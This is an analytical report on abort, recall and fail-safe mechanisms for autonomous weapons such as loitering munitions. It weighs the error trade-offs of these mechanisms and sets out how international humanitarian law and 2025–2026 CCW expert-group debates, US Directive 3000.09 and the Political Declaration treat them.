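# Fail-safe and abort mechanisms for autonomous weapons: requirements, failure modes and legal significance

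## What abort and fail-safe functions are, and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human action. Activation is the moment a person sets the weapon to search for and engage targets. Landmines are a simple example. More complex ones include some of the guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack. Abort and fail-safe functions exist because, after activation, a weapon may break down or meet a situation nobody expected.

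An abort is a person's command that stops an engagement (the application of force to one target) or a mission already under way. A fail-safe is a design feature that, without a command, puts the weapon in a less harmful condition, called a safe state, when a fault occurs or the weapon reaches a set limit. To reach that state, the weapon may disarm, fly home, turn aside or blow itself up.

### How the weapon finds its target

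According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, an autonomous weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or sound. Its software compares the readings with a target profile, a generalized description of a type of target, such as the radar signature of one kind of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike, so the person who activated the weapon cannot say in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

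According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, autonomous weapons can work where the enemy has cut communications and can react faster than a person. These advantages also make the weapons harder to stop, because an abort command may not reach a weapon working without a link, and a very fast weapon leaves little time to send one.

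The ICRC does not count weapons as autonomous if they only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) makes explicit that a weapon can still count as autonomous if an operator set its target parameters beforehand. This text is a draft from the group of governmental experts that discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

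In September 2026 the group agreed on a new description. It covers one or more weapons and other technology, "operating together", that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover a loose network in which one machine detects the target, a second confirms it and a third fires, with the roles changing as circumstances change. If Sari is right, an operator who aborts one munition might not stop the attack, because the network could pass the same wrong target to the next munition.

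The ICRC finds that armed forces currently use autonomous weapons typically against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. It also finds that a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. It sees those limits loosening, with more offensive loitering munitions, more kinds of target and work on swarms.

### One mission from plan to impact

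This report uses one hypothetical example throughout. An army wants to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defence radars. It sends a loitering munition to search a 20 km by 20 km area for 90 minutes. The munition has a command link to an operator, and its final dive takes 12 seconds.

During planning, staff choose the target profile, draw the boundary, set the time limit and decide what the munition will do if the link fails. They can cancel the attack at this stage without any loss. They also configure every automatic safeguard that will operate later, before they have seen what the munition's sensors will detect.

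*Launch and activation.* The munition flies to the area, and the operator activates it on arrival. Until then, the operator can call it back.

*Search.* For up to 90 minutes, the munition looks for a match across 400 square kilometres. The operator can recall it or end the search, and the time limit and the boundary both apply. Much can change in this time, since anyone moving at a little over 13 km/h, a gentle cycling pace, could cross the area before the search ends.

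*Selection* occurs when the sensors register something that fits the profile. If the munition has a self-check, it can first reject the match at this stage. This is also the earliest point at which anyone could know which object the munition is about to attack.

The final dive lasts twelve seconds, 1/450 of the search time. An abort command can still divert the munition if somebody sends it and the munition receives it and can still manoeuvre. During the dive, a car at 50 km/h covers about 170 metres, enough to bring it from well outside the blast area to beside the radar.

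If the warhead explodes, abort and fail-safe functions can no longer have any effect. If the munition finds no target, misses or fails to explode, it remains armed in the air or on the ground, and mechanisms are needed to disarm it.

### The functions, and the failure each one covers

The table matches five failures to the functions that address them. The weapon may select a wrong target. Circumstances may change after activation, so that an attack that was lawful at the start becomes unlawful. The weapon may malfunction. The operator may lose control of it. The enemy or a civilian may get hold of it afterwards.

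| Function | What sets it off | When it acts in the example | Failure it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human abort | A command to break off | Selection and dive | Wrong target, changed circumstances |
| Recall | A command to return or wait elsewhere | Flight out and search | Changed circumstances |
| Deactivation between engagements | A command that ends the weapon's permission to select targets | Search, before any selection | Changed circumstances, a run of wrong engagements |
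| Limits of time and area | A clock or a position reading | Search | Lost control, changed circumstances |
| Lost-link behaviour | No signal for a set period | Any time in flight | Lost control |
| Self-abort | The weapon's own check of the target or of itself | Selection and dive | Wrong target, malfunction |
| Self-destruct | A timer, a fault or a command | After a failed mission | Capture, lost control |
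| Self-neutralization | A timer, a fault or a command | After a failed mission | Danger to whoever finds it |
| Self-deactivation | A vital part, such as a battery, runs out | Later still | Failure of the other two mechanisms |

Deactivation between engagements matters most for a weapon that fires many times, such as a ship's defensive gun. One activation of the gun may lead to a dozen engagements, and an operator who sees it hit the wrong thing can deactivate it before it does so again. A loitering munition can strike only once, so there is no later engagement to prevent.

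Time and area limits offer only partial protection. A 90-minute limit ensures that the search ends, if the clock works, but doesn't affect what the munition hits before then. A boundary keeps the strikes inside the 400 square kilometres only if the munition's position reading is correct. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers that make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. A munition that takes its position from a spoofed satellite signal can cross the boundary while its own readings place it inside.

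The self-disarming mechanisms differ in what they leave behind. Self-destruction leaves fragments, while self-neutralization leaves an intact munition that cannot function. Self-deactivation has much the same result as self-neutralization, but it happens passively and later, as the battery drains. The ICRC treats self-deactivation as a backup to the other two. A 1907 Hague convention already required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some sensor-guided submunitions from its ban only if they have both electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

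No function in the table covers all five failures, and combining functions can still leave gaps. A broken link disables every function that needs a command. Lost-link behaviour then takes over, but it does not help when the link is working and nobody has noticed that the target is wrong. Self-abort could in principle catch that mistake, but it may rely on the same sensors and software that caused it.

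### Missed aborts and false aborts

A function that stops a weapon can fail in two ways. In a missed abort, the weapon should have stopped but did not, and civilians may be killed. In a false abort, the weapon stopped even though the attack was lawful and intended. If the target was an enemy radar, it keeps working, and aircraft that were relying on its destruction may fly into range of the missiles it guides.

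Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose the munition gives each possible target a score *s* for how well it fits the profile, and breaks off whenever *s* falls below a threshold *t*. The two error rates are then:

- missed-abort rate: the probability that *s* ≥ *t*, given that the weapon should stop;
- false-abort rate: the probability that *s* < *t*, given that the attack is lawful and intended.

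Raising *t* can never increase the first rate or decrease the second. If every real radar scored higher than every lookalike, a threshold between the two groups would avoid both errors. In practice, a radar under camouflage netting may score lower than a civilian installation in plain view, so the groups' scores overlap and somebody has to choose which error to accept.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 engagements should be aborted. A lenient threshold misses 20 of those aborts and falsely aborts 19 of the 950 lawful attacks. A strict threshold misses only 5 but falsely aborts 190. Because wrong attacks are rare in this example, the strict threshold stops more than eleven additional lawful attacks for each additional wrong attack it prevents. A humanitarian lawyer might well accept that trade-off, but a commander whose pilots depend on the strike might not, and might look for a way to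 switch the function off.

The same trade-off appears wherever a function has to act on uncertain signs. A munition set to abort after two seconds without a signal will do so whenever it passes behind a hill, while one set to wait ten minutes may attack long after its operator lost the ability to stop it. An operator under orders to abort in any doubt will miss fewer necessary aborts but make more unnecessary ones. However, better sensors can reduce both errors at once by separating the two groups of scores, and repairing a faulty receiver prevents missed aborts without causing more false ones.

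### The rules an attack has to meet

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties fight an armed conflict and whom they must protect. It places duties on states, parties to the conflict and individuals, and the expert group's 2025 draft adds that it places none on machines. An abort function therefore matters legally as a means by which a person meets, or fails to meet, their obligations.

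Under the principle of distinction, parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar is a military objective by its nature and will usually still be one an hour later. A requisitioned civilian truck is one only while it serves the army, so a target profile for such trucks could be correct at first but wrong an hour later.

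*Indiscriminate attacks.* IHL prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. It also prohibits attacks using means that cannot be directed at one, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. According to the ICRC, activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what else in the area might trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. In the example, the commander needs to know whether the munition could mistake a civilian airport's radar for a military one. A weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective in any normal use is always unlawful.

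The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if its planners may expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The judgement depends on what they could foresee, not on the outcome. For an autonomous weapon, it has to cover every place where the weapon could strike. States have long disputed whether the relevant advantage is that of a single strike or of the larger attack. The ICRC accepts that strikes on several radars may count together when they serve one attack on an air-defence system.

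The rule of precautions requires parties to a conflict to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions, meaning those practicable in the circumstances, to avoid or reduce harm to them. Parties must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether that duty continues after launch.

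Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that a change to a weapon's functions or effects calls for a new legal review. A software update that changes the threshold at which a weapon aborts its own attack would probably need one.

How these rules apply to an abort depends partly on when an "attack" begins, which IHL has not settled for autonomous weapons. The ICRC argues that each engagement is an attack that starts at activation, because that is the last time a person can make the legal assessment. It notes that the law of mines already applies several such rules when a mine is laid. On this reading, the attack in the example may last 90 minutes. If the attack begins only when the sensors find a match, it lasts about as long as the dive,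 and most of the time in which an operator could usefully intervene comes before the attack.

Additional Protocol I binds the states that have joined it, and the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are among those that have not. Most of its rules on attack are also customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and, as Boulanin and colleagues explain, binds all parties to armed conflicts. The ICRC cites both custom and the treaty for the rules on distinction, indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and precautions, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. For the duty to review weapons, it cites only Article 36 of the Protocol. According to the United Nations transcript of the expert group's September 2026 session, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each state reviews weapons under its own obligations, and that accepting the text's formulations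 does not make them settled custom.

There is agreement that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but not on what it requires. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina) traces many of the differences to old disputes over interpretation that autonomous weapons have intensified. Boulanin and colleagues identify a basic disagreement over whether IHL is concerned only with effects, so that any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful, or also requires human beings to make certain judgements. A treaty could settle the matter, but the convention's review conference in November 2026 did not open negotiations on one. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open, according to Løvold's report from Geneva, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI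 weapons* (2026).

Three views of abort and fail-safe functions have grown out of this dispute. The first is that existing law leaves the choice of safeguards to the user. The United States leans toward this view. It told the expert group that human control is a new term and not an IHL requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The second view, which the ICRC defends, is that it must be possible to stop every autonomous weapon, either by command or, if that fails, by a mechanism in the weapon itself. The third is that an abort function cannot make these weapons acceptable, because a machine should not select the target at all. The ICRC partly agrees, since it would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Supporters of the three views disagree about whether the duty to cancel an attack continues after launch, what should happen when an abort command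 cannot get through, and whether a person can notice and stop a wrong attack in time. They also disagree about whether a weapon can detect its own errors, whether a stopped weapon is safe, how anyone could show that an abort function is reliable enough, and who is responsible when it fails or the weapon never had one.

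## The view that existing law leaves the choice of safeguards to the user

IHL limits what commanders may attack and determines how much care they must take. On this view, commanders and their governments choose the equipment they use to take that care. A commander may need an abort function for a particular attack, but a weapon without one is not unlawful for that reason alone.

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), by two lawyers at the US Naval War College, was an early academic defence of this view. It replied to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban a few months earlier. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that existing law would already achieve most of a ban's purpose, because it would prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons outright and others only when misused. They also argued that a ban might increase civilian deaths if it ruled out weapons that would have harmed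 fewer civilians than the alternatives.

For Schmitt and Thurnher, the only substantive difference between fully autonomous weapons and supervised ones, such as the Patriot air-defence system, was that a person watches the supervised weapon and can override it. They did not treat this difference as deciding whether a weapon is lawful. They also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. That argument was weak even then, because Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, had been in service since the 1990s.

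### What the commander knew at the time

The main legal argument for this view is that IHL judges an attack from the commander's position at the time of the decision. A tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated northern Norway as they retreated. The judges accepted that the destruction might well look unnecessary in hindsight, but acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought it necessary on the information he had.

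The expert group adopted similar language in 2019, when it agreed that people must make certain judgements in good faith on the information available to them. The United States relied on that sentence in September 2026, according to machine-made transcripts of that month's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If an abort command would have prevented a wrong strike, this standard asks whether it was reasonable, judged beforehand, to launch the weapon without one. The wrong strike does not in itself show that anyone broke the law.

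Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty of precaution, does not mention radio links, timers or self-destruct devices. When states wanted a particular mechanism, they wrote it into a treaty, as they did for naval mines in 1907 and for some submunitions in 2008. Supporters of this view infer that users may choose the safeguard wherever no treaty specifies one. This seems reasonable, though the same treaties suggest that states did not always trust the general rules to produce the mechanisms they wanted.

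The standard also limits the user's freedom. Suppose an army has two radar-hunting munitions with the same warhead and range, but only one has an abort link. If civilians may enter the search area and the link is likely to work, a commander who picks the munition without it has probably failed to take a feasible precaution. Supporters of this view therefore accept that the circumstances of an attack can create a duty to use an abort function, but they object to a duty that applies to every attack.

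### Weapons that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it. A pilot using a fire-and-forget missile first identifies the target. The missile then locks on and attacks without human involvement, as Schmitt and Thurnher describe. Many of these missiles have no link through which the pilot could change the result. Armed forces routinely use both kinds of weapon, and states accept them as lawful. If the law required users to be able to stop a weapon after launch, most of the world's ammunition would be unlawful.

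This defeats the claim that IHL has always required an abort function in every weapon. It gives much less support to the claim that a loitering munition needs none, partly because a loitering munition can stay in the air much longer than a shell. A howitzer shell takes about a minute to reach a target 20 km away. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 80 metres in that time, so the gunners need to know who is within about 80 metres of the blast area. The munition in the running example may search for 90 minutes, in which the same person could walk 7.5 km. The area from which a pedestrian could reach the target grows with the square of the time, so it is 8,100 times as large. Few people would walk straight towards a radar, but the figure gives an idea of how quickly a commander's knowledge goes out of date.

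Early Tomahawk cruise missiles were lawful weapons even though they could fly for more than an hour and their crews could not recall or redirect them. A version that entered service in 2004 added a two-way satellite link. However, the older missiles flew to coordinates that people had already chosen, usually those of a fixed object, so if the intelligence was good, the planners knew what the missile would hit and could study its surroundings. The operator of an autonomous loitering munition knows only the type of target and the boundary of the search. An abort command may therefore be the only way to apply human judgement to the particular object an autonomous weapon is attacking.

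The comparison is most convincing for an autonomous weapon that searches a small area without civilians for a few minutes. In that case, the commander may know about as much as a gunner. The comparison becomes less convincing as the search gets longer and the area larger, and a general exemption from abort functions would have to cover those cases too.

### The costs of a compulsory link

A rule requiring a working link throughout the attack would also have military disadvantages. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an enemy can jam satellite communications or attack them through computer networks, and that a weapon that depends on its link cannot operate once the enemy cuts that link. Such a weapon also needs many personnel. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate of at least 55 people for a single remotely flown Predator drone. An enemy with direction-finding equipment can also use radio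 transmissions to locate the operator.

Singapore's main concern in September 2026 was speed. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate described an air-defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds and doubted that anyone could intervene meaningfully in that time. If no one can, a legal duty to provide an abort command would require equipment that the operator could hardly ever use.

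Limits set in advance can protect civilians even when the weapon has no link. In the example, cutting the search from 90 minutes to ten would reduce the distance a pedestrian could cover from 7.5 km to about 830 metres. Staff could also shrink the boundary until it contained no homes or roads, or launch at an hour when the roads are empty. Czechia told the group that people can exercise judgement by setting such limits before deployment, along with the conditions under which the weapon starts and stops. A munition with no link may well endanger fewer civilians over an empty plain than a linked munition would over a town.

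These arguments count against a compulsory link but not against automatic fail-safes such as a timer that ends the search, since a timer works under jamming and gives off no signal. An army that needs to attack through jamming can still build its munitions to disarm themselves when the time runs out.

### The governments that oppose a legal duty

The United States made the most detailed case for this view at the September 2026 session. On 1 September, its delegate said that control and human judgement help states comply with IHL but "are not and should not be legal rules or standards". The delegate added that automated controls have been part of weapons for decades and carry out decisions that people have made. The group's draft listed the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon among its control measures, but the delegate found it difficult to see why the rules on attack would always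 require it.

India objected to the same item on more practical grounds. Its delegate told the group that users may not always be able to deactivate a weapon in time, and that whether they can depends on the weapon's design. India also wanted the text to allow other ways of aborting, such as redirecting the weapon to another target.

Russia accepted that people must exercise judgement and control, but wanted each state to choose its own methods. It opposed requiring a forecast of the weapon's effects as part of that control, and asked who would later decide whether a forecast had been correct. According to the United Nations transcript, however, Russia accepted the item on deactivation as written. It regarded the entries on the list as examples, so accepting this one did not commit it to anything.

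Israel considers existing IHL sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. On 1 September, its delegate asked the group to focus on the legal outcome of an attack instead of the decision-making process behind it. The delegate described the listed measures as practical tools that may help in some circumstances. On that reasoning, two armies whose attacks have equally lawful results have complied equally well, even if only one could have stopped its weapons.

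The next day, Israel turned to a clause that would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". It wanted to keep only the part about limiting effects. According to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before the attack. In Israel's view, lawful use does not depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects, because unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States also objected to the clause, saying that it was unclear and duplicated another paragraph, and declined to support a new prohibition.

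Israel is right that IHL does not demand certainty. A gunner does not break the law when a gust of wind carries a shell off course. But the disputed clause referred to what IHL requires, so it did not clearly demand certainty either. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing obligations. In a joint statement recorded in the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security said that the duties to take precautions and to weigh civilian harm presuppose that somebody can foresee the effects of the attack. A commander cannot estimate the expected harm from a munition without some idea of what it will do.

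Israel's argument also strengthens the case for abort functions, because if commanders often cannot foresee what a weapon will do, they have more reason to want a way of stopping it. Yet Israel opposed making either foresight or a particular control measure compulsory. That position is consistent if other precautions are good enough, but it relies heavily on them. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the clause does not appear in the group's final report.

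Customary law requires both consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law requires that practice. Türkiye argued that neither has developed far enough to create a separate rule requiring human control over the use of force, though it said it fully agreed with human control as a matter of policy. It also wanted weapons to keep enough autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves under jamming or cyberattack, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that every weapon must stop when its link fails.

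On 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the word "must" binds each state only as far as its existing obligations go. In Türkiye's view, references to control and judgement do not set a new legal standard or require constant direct human control in every phase of use. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the group would agree on anything because of American and Russian opposition. The group adopted its report by consensus that evening, but Türkiye's statement gives other states little basis for citing the report against Türkiye as evidence of a duty to build abort functions.

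Pakistan probably gave the best reply to these governments. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If the law requires only care, a diligent commander has done enough even when they cannot stop the weapon after changing their mind. Supporters of the present view would answer that no gunner can stop a shell after firing it either, so the disagreement depends on how closely a loitering munition resembles a shell.

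### Directive 3000.09: fail-safes as policy

The United States denies that the law requires fail-safes, but it has ordered its own forces to build them since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, and that version was still current on 2 January 2025, the date of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised or replaced it since then. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, so there should be a record of any revision.

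The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities. The table compares the clauses that matter most for stopping a weapon.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set limits | The weapon completes engagements in the time its commander intended, or else ends them or *seeks* an operator's input before going on | Adds geographic area and other operational limits; the weapon must end the engagement or *obtain* the input |
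| Failures | Robust enough to minimize failures that could cause unintended engagements or let unauthorized parties take control | Robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures |
| Unauthorized parties | Safeties, anti-tamper devices and information security to match the possible harm | Much the same, with updated cybersecurity rules |
| Switching on and off | Clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions | The same |
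| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start selecting their own targets | The same |

The clause on set limits comes closest to a compulsory fail-safe. In the 2023 version, a weapon that cannot finish within its limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". If the running example's munition reached the end of its 90 minutes with a dead link, it could not obtain input and would have to stop. The 2012 wording was looser and arguably allowed a munition to seek input, receive none and carry on. The clause binds the people who design and test the weapon. But it applies only when the weapon reaches a set limit, so it may not stop a munition from diving on a civilian radar inside the boundary.

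The clause on failures sets an aim that the department must make weapons "sufficiently robust" to meet, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient, and the word "minimize" leaves room for cost and military need. The 2012 clause covered only failures themselves. The 2023 version added their consequences, which the 2012 statement of purpose had already mentioned. Fail-safes often limit the consequences of a failure rather than prevent it, for example by making a munition crash harmlessly when its guidance breaks.

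Designers must protect the weapon against unauthorized parties, with more protection where an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause more harm. The department decides what protection is "appropriate". This matters for abort functions because an enemy may try to use any channel that carries an abort command.

The clause on deactivation requires the operators' controls to be easy for trained operators to understand and to come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not require the operator to be able to deactivate the weapon at every moment after launch, and it does not mention a communications link. A munition that its crew can deactivate only while it is on the launcher could arguably comply.

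The lost-communications clause stops a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone from becoming autonomous when the link fails. The weapon may still attack a target that an operator selected earlier, but it may not choose a new one. The clause uses "must", so it is a duty. It does not cover weapons that the department has approved as autonomous, which may go on selecting targets without a link as long as they satisfy the other clauses.

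Senior officials check many of these requirements before approving a weapon. A covered weapon needs approval before formal development and again before it enters service. At each stage, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must approve it. Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous ones and supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

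The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". The design requirements still apply after a waiver, but senior officials no longer check whether the weapon meets them, even though time is short and mistakes are probably more likely. The department can also rewrite the whole directive, since it is an internal policy. Congress would receive an explanation, but the notification rule does not give it a veto.

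### The Political Declaration on military AI

The United States has asked other governments to accept a weaker commitment. In February 2023, it proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding.

The February text borrowed from the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 also applies to autonomous weapons. Under those principles, the Pentagon will build AI systems with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The February text asked other states to design their military AI in the same way, but used "should" instead of "will".

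The November revision relaxed this further by changing deactivation from a feature that every system should have to an example of a possible response. States should now adopt appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it. The declaration creates no duty to do so, and therefore has no waiver procedure. A state can endorse it, field a munition that nobody can switch off after launch, and cite a time limit or a small search area as the appropriate safeguard.

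## The view that every autonomous weapon must be possible to stop

The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The ICRC argues that users must make up for this by limiting the weapon before activating it and keeping the ability to intervene afterwards.

Most supporters of this view want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The ICRC has recommended such a treaty since 2021. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, as well as those that target people. It would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of the remaining weapons, and require people to supervise them closely enough to intervene and deactivate them in time.

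### How limits and intervention work together

A simple model compares the two safeguards. Suppose that objects the munition would mistake for a radar turn up at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour, and that an operator stops a share *c* of the attacks on them. For a search of area *A* and duration *T*, the expected number of wrong attacks is roughly:

*r* × *A* × *T* × (1 − *c*)

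The model overstates the danger when mistakes are common, because a loitering munition can strike only once.

In the running example, the munition searches 400 km² for 1.5 hours, so *A* × *T* is 600. If staff cut the search to a 5 km by 5 km square and ten minutes, *A* × *T* falls by a factor of 144, to about 4.2. To reduce the danger by the same factor through aborts alone, the operator would have to stop more than 99% of the wrong attacks.

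Tight limits can therefore protect civilians better than an abort function, but they also make the weapon more likely to miss its target, because the radar may be elsewhere in the original 400 km². Sixteen munitions could cover the whole area for ten minutes with a ninth of the original danger, but they would all miss a radar that arrived after that.

Limits also cannot respond to new information. If a minibus parks beside the radar in the eighth minute, the attack will go ahead unless a person can still intervene or the munition can detect the danger on its own. The best reason to ask for both limits and an abort command is that they fail in different conditions, since jamming can block a command but does not affect a timer.

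### What the ICRC says the law already requires

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate told the expert group's September 2026 session that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The ICRC believes this duty follows from existing rules, under which users must be able to foresee what their weapons will do, aim them and keep the harm within legal bounds.

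If the law is concerned with effects, an abort function is only one way to comply, and a brief search over an empty plain may not need one. The ICRC responded by treating a short list of measures, including a responsible chain of command, operational limits and the ability to deactivate the weapon, as the minimum for every autonomous weapon. The delegate said that all of them are required, although the details will vary, and that states must not present them as optional.

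The ICRC also argued that this minimum is undemanding. The list sets no maximum area or search time, and the ICRC said the list reflects what armed forces already do. The items on limits and deactivation require only that the user be able to do these things, so an operator who could have aborted an attack but reasonably decided not to would have complied.

It is harder to show that existing law requires this minimum. Armed forces may supervise their autonomous weapons because it is prudent, not because they believe the law requires it, and several governments deny that it does. Canada called human judgement of paramount importance, but its delegate said that the measures should depend on context, are not existing obligations and need not all apply together. The ICRC's general principle seems well founded, and it may well require an abort function when a weapon searches for a long time near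 civilians, but a duty to build one into every autonomous weapon would probably be new law.

Other proposals would have come closer to such a duty. The group considered a phrase under which people should remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating. In the example, that would cover the full 90 minutes and the 12-second dive, so a munition whose operator lost the link halfway through would no longer comply. Singapore objected that the phrase seemed to imply constant human control, which it considered impossible in practice.

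Pakistan had proposed a definition with a similar effect a year earlier. As Hankyoreh 21 describes it, human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control means the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, halting one in progress, or changing its method or target. Under this definition, a person who cannot halt an attack does not have full control of it, however carefully they planned it.

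### What a new treaty would add

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed that summer's draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. It also proposed two more rules so that the text would do more than restate IHL.

One ICRC proposal would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law, including through attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police would use them and armed groups would acquire them.

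The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC is concerned about objects whose status can change before the strike, such as a bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians.

Both rules would reduce the need for aborts. A soldier can surrender during the munition's 12-second dive, and somebody would then have to stop the attack almost at once. That problem does not arise with a radar, which also rarely becomes civilian property during a search. The restriction would also be a military disadvantage, because it would rule out autonomous attacks on bridges or requisitioned trucks, which are military objectives only because of their location or use. Armies could still attack them with weapons whose targets a person selects.

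Neither rule would guarantee that anyone could stop the weapon, since a munition without a command link could comply with both as long as it searched only for radars. The general requirement on stopping was in a separate clause of the expert group's drafts.

### The deactivation clause of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS draft text of 18 December 2025 lists measures through which states should ensure human judgement and control. One is to ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. This measure does not require that people be able to stop every autonomous weapon, because the "and/or" lets a weapon meet it with such a mechanism alone.

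The word "should" makes the clause a recommendation. Elsewhere, the same draft describes some uses as "prohibited" and says states "shall" refrain from acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL and "must" ensure individual accountability. Under another paragraph, states must take the listed measures into account in design, development and use. A state would therefore depart from the text if it never considered a deactivation function, but not if it considered one and decided it was too expensive. The list is also open-ended, which helps a state argue that another measure is enough.

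The draft gives no figure for *timely* and does not say what the deactivation has to be in time for. If the aim is to save people near a wrong target, the command has to take effect before the warhead explodes, which leaves at most 12 seconds once the example's munition has begun its dive. If the aim is to end a search that has gone wrong, a few minutes may be enough. A munition that took five minutes to shut down could satisfy the second reading, but nobody could stop it once it had begun to dive. The clause also does not say who must be able to deactivate the weapon or at which stages of the mission.

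The *and/or* in the clause lets a state choose between deactivation and a self-disarming mechanism. The table applies the clause to five versions of the munition, each of which begins to dive on a civilian radar 40 minutes into the search.

| Version of the munition | Does it fit the clause? | Can a person stop the wrong attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command link and self-destruct timer | Yes | Yes, if the command arrives in time |
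| Command link only | Yes | Yes, if the command arrives in time |
| No link, self-destructs after 90 minutes | Yes | No |
| No link, goes dead when its battery runs out | Yes | No |
| No link, and stays armed indefinitely | No | No |

A munition with no human abort can therefore comply by destroying itself at the end of its mission. In the extreme case, a munition with a battery-powered fuze will eventually go dead anyway, so the manufacturer could argue that it meets the clause without adding anything to the design.

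It is reasonable to allow some choice because weapons differ. A ship's defensive gun needs an off switch but should not self-destruct, while a naval mine that cannot receive commands needs an automatic way to become harmless. The clause could have covered both by requiring deactivation on command wherever a link is feasible and a self-disarming mechanism wherever the link might fail. That would be closer to the view of the ICRC, which sees the mechanism as a fallback for the command, whereas under the December text the mechanism can replace the command altogether.

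### From the December text to the final report

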